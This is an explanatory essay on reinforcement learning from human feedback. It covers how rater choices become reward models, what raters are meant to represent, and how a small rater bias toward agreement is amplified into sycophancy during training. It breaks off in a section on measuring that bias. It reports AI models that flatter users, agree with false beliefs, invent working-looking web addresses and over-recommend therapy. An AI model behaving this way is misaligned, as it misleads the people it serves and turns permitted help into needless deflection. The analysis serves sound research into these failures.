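# Can better raters correct an AI objective built on human approval?

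## How human approval becomes a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web, but this alone does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, gives an example. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has been through only this first stage, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences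 and stops.

Developers turn to human judgement because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but not whether a poem is good or a reply sounds kind. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject that people also find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. So developers collect these choices from raters. A rater is anyone whose judgement of answers is used in training, whether a paid worker, an expert or a user.

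A rater supplies approval, a favourable rating based on what that person can see at the time. The target is what the designers or users want from the system, such as a correct answer or advice that serves the person who asked. Value misspecification is a mismatch between the target and the objective the system is trained on. When an assistant flatters its users or confidently states a falsehood, the raters may have judged badly, in which case better raters would fix the problem. Or approval may be the wrong thing to optimise, whoever gives it.

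### Where "helpful" and "harmless" came from

The usual criteria for rating answers go back to the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant in line with human values should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they were "simple and memorable" and thought they covered most of what people want. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one does not insult or discriminate, and it refuses to help with dangerous acts. An appendix gives a more demanding definition of helpfulness, which is always trying to do what is in people's best interests. This definition does not involve approval. The appendix leaves open whose interests should count and how to combine them when people differ.

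Four months later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. They did not define the words further and let their paid workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. The workers held written conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task they asked for help with anything that can be done in text, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red teaming), and picked the *more harmful* response. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers did not collect a separate dataset for honesty. Their instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful,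 but they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking.

The result was a helpful-and-harmless training objective, learned from people's judgements of which answers are more helpful and less harmful. In the data, workers' choices between two texts stood in for the best interests of a person, which the definition had referred to.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, an answer can't be both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues found that models trained to predict mainly one kind of choice did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both helped, and larger models coped better with any given mixture. Askell and colleagues had argued that conflicts within one person are only apparent, since a painful truth can still be in that person's best interest. But conflicts between people are real, however the criteria are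 defined.

Some of the trouble came from the instruction the researchers gave workers. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the harmlessness data. A flat refusal is enough to score well on a dangerous request, and workers told to always pick the worse response show a model what to avoid but never what a thoughtful reply looks like. More careful workers following the same instruction would have produced data with the same gap.

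*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT later inherited. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. A rater who followed the training instructions perfectly therefore applied different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the model.

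### From one choice to a trained model

InstructGPT is a convenient example of the process because Ouyang and colleagues published the details. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user types in), and the language model learned to imitate these answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts and produced the starting model.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

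These comparisons train a reward model, which is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. The number is a prediction about raters. The link between score and choice is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores from the reward model, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application to summaries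 of Reddit posts, describes its reward this way.

Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. For each pair of answers, the error is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so there is no score at which an answer becomes harmless. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) objects on similar grounds that a preference for the less harmful of two answers tolerates harm, since both may be harmful. The objection is correct about any single comparison.

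Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an evaluator who always values one kind of answer at 1. The evaluator values a second kind at 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognise its worth, and at 0 in the rest. The second kind is worth more to the evaluator on average, 4 against 1, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores the first kind about 0.4 points higher. Bai and colleagues let their workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but used the marks only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

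In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The raters' judgement governs this stage only through its imitation. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

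where x is a prompt and y an answer to it. The symbol π (the "policy") stands for the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and π_ref is the starting model, which stays fixed. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref: take the answers that π now gives, compare how likely each is under π and under π_ref, and average the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two models behave identically. An answer that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start contributes about 2.3. The developers set β, the price of moving away. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

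The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on ratings of only certain kinds of answer, and its scores become unreliable on other kinds. Casper and colleagues cite early experiments in which models without the penalty often learned to produce nonsense. Yet Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at only 0.001. With divergences typically below 100, the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison, and they suspected it was unnecessary. The penalty a run needs probably depends on the quality of the reward model and the length of training. The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, not whether an answer is true or good for the person who asked.

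Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the newly trained model's answers, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week for about five weeks. The method does increase approval. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time. The answers also improved in some of the ways that approval is meant to track. When an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

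### Target, rating and learned reward

The discussion so far involves three different quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for the official web page on renewing a passport. Answer A is a tidy paragraph with a plausible web address that doesn't work. Answer B names the responsible office and warns that the assistant cannot confirm the web address.

| Quantity | What it is | In the example |
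|---|---|---|
| Target | What the designers or users really want | The traveller finds the right page, so B is better |
| Human rating | The choice a rater makes on what is visible | The rater does not open the link and picks A |
| Learned reward | The reward model's imitation of such choices | r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, which predicts that 73 raters in 100 pick A |

The gap between target and rating in this example has occurred in practice. Bai and colleagues report that their workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, although a fake address is one of the easiest lies to expose.

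Error can also enter when a reward model learns from ratings, even if the raters judge correctly. Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a question about American presidential elections. One plainly admitted ignorance, and the other fluently described the Electoral College but got numbers wrong, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The researchers marked the admission as better, but their reward models strongly preferred the other reply. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because the text was unlike anything in the training data, which was all model-written. More generally, Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same ratings, even if the ratings are correct and unlimited in number. A reward model for the passport question might learn that web addresses please people, and favour them even in answers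 where any rater would find them pointless.

The distance from target to learned reward can be less than the sum of those two gaps, because a reward model can average out individual raters' mistakes. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, though Bai and colleagues doubted that the sample was typical. But averaging does not correct a mistake that most raters share. If nearly all of them leave the link unopened, more ratings only increase the reward model's confidence that A is the better answer.

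Standard measurements catch only part of this. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual accuracy of reward models at 60 to 75% on ratings held back from training. For InstructGPT the figure was about 72%, almost exactly the rate at which its raters agreed with one another, so there was little left to gain by imitating them more closely. But even a perfect score would show only that the reward model prefers whichever answer the raters prefer. Developers often judge the finished model by human preference too, and that test misses the same problems as the training. InstructGPT's 85% comes from such a test. The fall in made-up information is better evidence about the target, because the raters were checking for a specific fault.

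### What "better raters" can mean

Human ratings are no longer the only training signal. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with the judgements of a model working from written principles. In mathematics and programming, developers now reward answers that pass an automatic check. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process, but still a core stage that developers cannot easily do without. It matters most for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, where no program can check the answer.

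For that part of training, "better raters" can mean at least four things. Raters can be more careful. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay per example, which encourages raters to rush, and a rater with more time would have opened the link in answer A. Raters can also be more expert. If the link works but the page describes last year's rules, even a careful rater will miss the problem, but a passport official would spot it at once.

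Raters can also be more diverse, or more representative of the people the system affects. This changes whose wishes count as the target more than it removes mistakes. In the early projects, raters agreed with each other, or with researchers, 63 to 77% of the time. Ordinary reward modelling treats the remaining disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. For example, raters who all renew their passports in their home country may never notice that an answer about renewal is useless to someone living abroad.

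Finally, raters can have better assistance, such as more time to search, a tool that opens every link, or another AI model that points out likely errors. Assistance lets them see more before they approve an answer, but it also makes them depend on the tool.

None of the four directly controls how a reward model generalises from the ratings it gets. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which require a different approach. The tractable problems include raters' lapses of attention and unrepresentative hiring. The fundamental ones include the difficulty of judging very hard tasks, how easily people can be misled, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, and they draw it mostly by argument.

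Errors can enter at any step between the target and the finished model. Better raters can correct only those that would disappear if the raters were as good as people can be. A dead link is one such error, since anyone who clicks on it can see the fault. Correcting the others requires changing something other than the raters.

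## What a rater's judgement is supposed to represent

A company has to decide what a rating is for before it can say which raters are better. Suppose two raters disagree about whether an answer on gun control is harmful. If the company wants its own policy applied, the better rater is the one who knows the policy. If it wants to find out what the public thinks, neither rater is better, and it needs to ask more people.

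### Three roles for a rater

Developers rarely say what a rater's judgement is supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have. In the first, extension, raters should answer as the designers would, because the designers have no time to judge every case themselves. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they can overrule the rater, whose answer was only meant to predict theirs.

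A rater can also supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a song lyric offensive. Designers who disagree with such a rating have a reason to reconsider, and would be irrational to ignore it.

In the last role, raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne doesn't think a lone crowdworker has this authority. A randomly chosen group that represents the population might, provided the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, much as some philosophers would choose legislators by lot. One objection is that the company hires the raters and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies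 and then don't interfere with them. A company could do the same in principle, but if it remains free to discard verdicts it dislikes, it has kept the authority for itself.

Each role needs different people, questions and checks, and a different rule for aggregating raters' judgements into one training signal.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine ratings |
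|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own answers, and among raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Majority verdict, usually |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | The share of raters on each side |
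| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of agreement | A rule that is fair to those who lose, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

Agreement among raters is a good sign only when a question has a single correct answer. On a question of fact, three raters who are each right 70% of the time, and who make mistakes independently, produce a correct majority 78% of the time, so the majority is a better guide than one rater. But if 60% of a community finds a lyric harmless and 40% finds it offensive, the result to record is that split. A company that records only the majority view, or drops the 40% as unreliable, loses this information.

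Some roles conflict. A company cannot give raters authority and also select them for agreeing with its staff, since their authority rests on their independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater cannot follow both the designers' opinion and an independent standard when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception if the designers themselves want raters to follow the facts or the community's views, in which case they should choose people who are good at that. Evidence and authority combine most easily. For example, people can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

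The mixture can also appear in a company's public statements. The company might announce that independent experts or ordinary citizens shaped its assistant, after screening out those who disagreed with its researchers. Coyne warns that the raters then appear partly responsible for harm, although the company kept control throughout.

A single answer may involve several roles. Coyne would let the designers settle the assistant's tone, treat medication doses as a matter of fact, use evidence about the community to judge offensiveness, and let a representative public decide whether the assistant takes a stance on controversial political questions. Each role would have its own raters and procedure, which costs more than a single pipeline. Someone must also decide how much each set of ratings counts when they conflict. Coyne gives no rule for this, and notes only that the designers, people with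 evidence or the public could make that decision.

### Two pipelines from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a fairly clear case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Before hiring its contractors, OpenAI compared their rankings of answers with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded sample answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Once work began, the researchers settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

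Other parts of the process fit a different role, in which raters give evidence about communities. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and they asked candidates to assess their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about such groups. Coyne also criticises the instruction to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could take it as a request to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. If contractors interpreted it differently, their ratings measured different things, which might help explain why raters in such projects often disagree.

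The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening. The screening may still have worked, because it selected people for agreement with the researchers and for sensitivity to harm, and people who are alike in those respects can still disagree about other things.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and chose workers by spot-checking their side of the conversations. They guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be better judges of the answers. Apart from banning a few workers whose output was very poor, they did not filter anyone by the quality of their ratings. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classifies these ratings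 as evidence, because the workers were supposed to contribute their own judgement. Researchers and workers discussed hard cases in a chat channel, which made that judgement less independent, though Coyne concedes that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. It is poor if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, because a rater who often departs from that judgement is not doing the job. If the ratings are meant as evidence about facts, the disagreement is a sign that someone is wrong, possibly the researchers. If they are meant as evidence about what the public finds helpful, a handful of AI researchers is the wrong standard of comparison. Because the project had left the meaning of the words open, the figure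 alone cannot show whether Anthropic needed different workers.

### Whether there is a preference to record

All three roles assume that raters have a judgement to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

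Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording may lead to a different verdict. A measurement artefact arises when the task goes wrong, for example because a rater skips the text or misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the rater's other views and choices, and is the only type ready for training. The researchers recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking more carefully where preferences are constructed, and fixing the task where it produces artefacts.

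They tested for these types in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers looked for pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In their main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger set of pairs and got 55%, so it is uncertain how common inconsistent scoring is.

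To exclude differences in content, the researchers then kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The answer might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases were artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the question. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled view.

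These percentages apply only to ratings that the researchers picked for their inconsistency, so they do not measure how common non-attitudes are in general. Sorting the ratings also required interpretation. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they had assumed from the start that nobody could have a preference about such exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical to an observer.

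The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to an AI are. The researchers examined 673 observations from 100 raters on seven pairs of similar requests. Three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Raters' scores for these were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The other four pairs differed in substance, and raters scored the milder request as clearly more harmful in 8% of cases. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent or milder, and another person might decide differently.

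Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. For each rater in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. They then split the raters at the median. The steadier half scored requests as 13.19 points more harmful on average. Removing the less steady half would raise the overall average by about half that much, although the abstract describes the full gap as the shift that filtering produces. In simulations with five raters per request, removing the less steady raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

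However, requests within one theme can differ greatly in severity, so by this measure a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones will look less steady than one who calls everything in the theme harmful. The results show that verdicts depend heavily on which raters a company keeps, but not that the stricter verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering yields a better reward model.

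An unstable choice can still carry information. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a score difference of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning for constructed preferences. They object that the formula also produces scores from choices that reflect no preference, and from choices that depend on something the model should not learn, such as which answer the rater saw first. Their argument gives developers a reason to test ratings before using them, but does not justify discarding every rating that varies.

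### What screening, pay and working conditions can remove

Developers usually try to deal with unreliable ratings by choosing raters carefully. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria: agreement with other raters and agreement with experts. A short screening test may achieve little. For *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of harmful YouTube videos, 544 crowdworkers were each paid $2 to classify 25 videos. About 94% passed the five screening questions, but agreement among the three workers who judged each video was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

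Longer training changes raters' judgements more. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, used 70 full-time workers from a specialist firm, which tested them before hiring and checked their work against the researchers' standards. Early on, workers and researchers disagreed about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. This is a success if raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but the training also removed some information about what people think of answers on gun control.

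A company also cannot simply hire people who rate consistently. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, raters' age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Some people who had passed attention checks still gave inconsistent ratings.

Carelessness is easier to correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who considers some comparisons properly and flips a coin for the rest. If raters flip a coin for one comparison in five, a 75% preference for answer A shows up as 70%. A still wins, and more ratings will make this clear. The coin flips waste money and make the preference harder to detect, but they don't favour any particular kind of answer.

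The usual way to catch careless raters is to compare their choices with an expert's, but this works poorly when the answers are close in quality. Suppose 60% of careful people would choose A. A careful rater and a careful expert who both reflect that split agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a rater who chooses at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions. A company that can pay for that much expert checking could have the experts do the rating instead.

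Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice. In their model, the probability that a rater makes the same choice both times is

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of comparisons the rater considers properly, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how unstable the rater's choices are even then. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95% of their choices, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. This difference is much easier to detect than 52% against 50%, and it does not depend on whether other people share the rater's taste. Repetition is also cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

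The method works well only if δ is small. That is doubtful for contested questions if preferences are as unstable as Ghafouri and colleagues believe. If δ is 0.5, a rater who is always careful repeats only 75% of their choices. A rater with a δ of 0.1 who flips a coin for 44% of comparisons would repeat the same share. Repeating questions can therefore reveal unstable ratings, but it cannot distinguish a lazy rater from a conscientious one who has no settled view. Cutting the conscientious rater's pay would be unfair and would not make their view more settled.

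Test questions with known answers avoid some of this difficulty. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to pick the safer answer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the participants, the tests looked like the other comparisons. In this group, those who passed gave the expected answer to 92.2% of the remaining questions, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. The other half saw tests that told them which answer to select, and the gap was smaller, at 90.3% compared with 83.3%.

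Disguised tests are therefore somewhat better at identifying careful raters. The experiment does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to all participants. In theory a bonus should make raters more careful, but those who know there is a pass mark also have a reason to do just enough to clear it. Liu and colleagues prove that with n test questions, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so quadrupling the number of tests reduces the loss by slightly more than half. The tests also need clear answers, so they can show whether a rater is reading attentively but not how well the rater judges difficult cases.

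Better working conditions might remove a different kind of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress, for instance from reading about abuse and suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If strained raters supply 20% of the ratings, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't remove this shift. If the raters work for the same vendor under the same conditions, their preferences may also shift together, and checks of their agreement will miss the change.

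Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured any such effect, and their numbers are illustrations. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little is known about people who compare AI answers. Their proposed audit would give models 200 prompts and check whether comforting language appears mostly in replies to people in distress. Even a positive result could have other causes, such as a company's deliberate choice to make its assistant warm. A direct test would require controlled experiments or companies' records of what each rater saw and chose over time. Decent pay and psychological support are worth providing for the workers' own sake, but their effect on the ratings is unknown.

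### When a consistent rater answers a different question

Consistency checks also miss a rater who always interprets "helpful" in an unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is sound. A rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" will choose the encouraging answer over the accurate one. The rater will make the same choice if shown the comparison again a week later, and will pass test questions with obvious answers. If most raters read the word this way, they will also agree with one another.

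To find such differences, researchers have to ask raters what they mean. *Are Akpans Trick or Treat* (2022), a study of bias in assistants, had workers describe their own criteria for a helpful reply before they saw the researchers' definition. After the rating task, workers answered a question about whether the definition had left anything out, and received extra pay for thoughtful answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters and testing statistically whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

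How designers should respond to a rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" depends on the rater's role. If they wanted raters to apply the designers' own judgement, the rater has made a mistake, and a clearer instruction may correct it. If they wanted evidence about what people value in an assistant, they have learned that some people value support. At Anthropic in 2022, a worker who read "helpful" this way was following the instructions, and the resulting comparison recorded only which answer the worker had picked.

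## How a small bias in ratings grows during training

Even if raters pick a supportive answer over an accurate one only 52% of the time, training can give the assistant a much stronger bias towards supportive answers. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user against the evidence or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses its simplest form, agreement with a user's false belief, and works out when training makes it more common.

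### From biased comparisons to a biased model

In one test prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively, but wrongly, guesses that it can. The model's possible answers either agree with the user or correct the mistake. Suppose raters who see one answer of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time, because it seems kinder or because they believe it themselves.

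A reward model trained on these choices has to reproduce the 60% preference for agreeing answers, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it scores them ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points higher than correcting ones. This assumes, for simplicity, that all answers within a group have the same score.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If training reached the best possible value of its objective, the probability of each answer would be

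π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues define β as one divided by the price of moving away from the starting model, so its meaning here is the reverse of its meaning in the training objective given earlier. A larger β means more optimisation pressure, a stronger push towards answers with high reward.

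Training turns a fixed difference in score into a multiplier on the odds. In the example, it multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.405β), or 1.5^β. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time before training, which is odds of 3 to 7. At β = 1 the odds grow by half, and the model agrees 39% of the time. At β = 10 they grow 58-fold, and it agrees 96% of the time, even though the raters favored agreement only 60 to 40.

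The same calculation for other raters, with the model again starting at 30%, gives these rates of agreement:

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Score gap | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.405 | 39% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 32% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 48% | −0.080 | 28% | 16% | 1% |

Replacing the 60% raters with 52% raters helps a great deal at β = 10. But at β = 50 the model agrees with the false belief 96% of the time, the same rate as with the 60% raters at β = 10. The better raters delay the drift by a factor of five but don't stop it. That delay may be sufficient if the developers stop training early enough.

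If raters prefer the agreeing answer 48% of the time, the drift reverses, and more training makes the model more truthful. Under strong training pressure, lowering that rate from 52% to 48% therefore matters much more than lowering it from 60% to 52%.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to limit this growth. A rise from 30% to 96% agreement on one prompt adds about 1.0 to the divergence. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic, this subtracts 0.001 points of reward, while the extra agreement adds about 0.27. This coefficient corresponds to β = 1,000, although real training runs stop well before they reach the ideal solution.

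The same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply it to their hypothesis that strained raters favour comforting answers. In their example, raters prefer the comforting answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. This creates a score gap of 0.12, which at β = 10 multiplies the odds of a comforting answer by 3.3. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group, their ratings would carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation would make the bias harder to detect, but not larger.

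### What decides the direction of the drift

Real answers within a group do not all have the same score. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general result. Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for all others. Then

(frequency of g after training) − (frequency before) = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers to a prompt. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have, on average, a larger exponential weight than the rest. This is true of any behaviour, including long answers and flattery as well as agreement. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's initial frequency, so a model that never agrees with a particular false belief has nothing for training to amplify.

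When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the condition becomes a comparison of average scores. Agreement increases if the mean gap is positive:

E[r | agrees] − E[r | corrects] > 0

To trace this gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. Take a random agreeing answer y₁ and a random correcting answer y₀ from the starting model, and let P be the probability that raters prefer y₁. The statistic is the average log odds over all such pairs:

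B = E[ln(P / (1 − P))]

Only these mixed pairs matter, because comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show how agreement scores against correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model learns their preferences perfectly, B equals the mean gap. If the fit is imperfect, the mean gap is still positive as long as B exceeds the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

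B is an average of log odds, so its sign can differ from the raters' overall tendency. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, yet B is −0.09. A developer who checked only B before training would predict that agreement will fall, and under very weak training it does fall slightly. But by β = 1 the model has almost stopped giving the terrible answers and gives the better agreeing answers more often, so agreement has risen from 30% to 37%.

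The same sensitivity to extreme scores can also favour truthful answers. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing answers have the higher average score, but a few corrections score far above all other answers. Weak training increases agreement, but this reverses under strong training because those few corrections come to dominate. Raters who recognise an outstanding correction and consistently prefer it could therefore do more good than their effect on the average score suggests.

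### How much bias real ratings contain

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure the bias. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the helpful-and-harmless data that Anthropic collected in 2022. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

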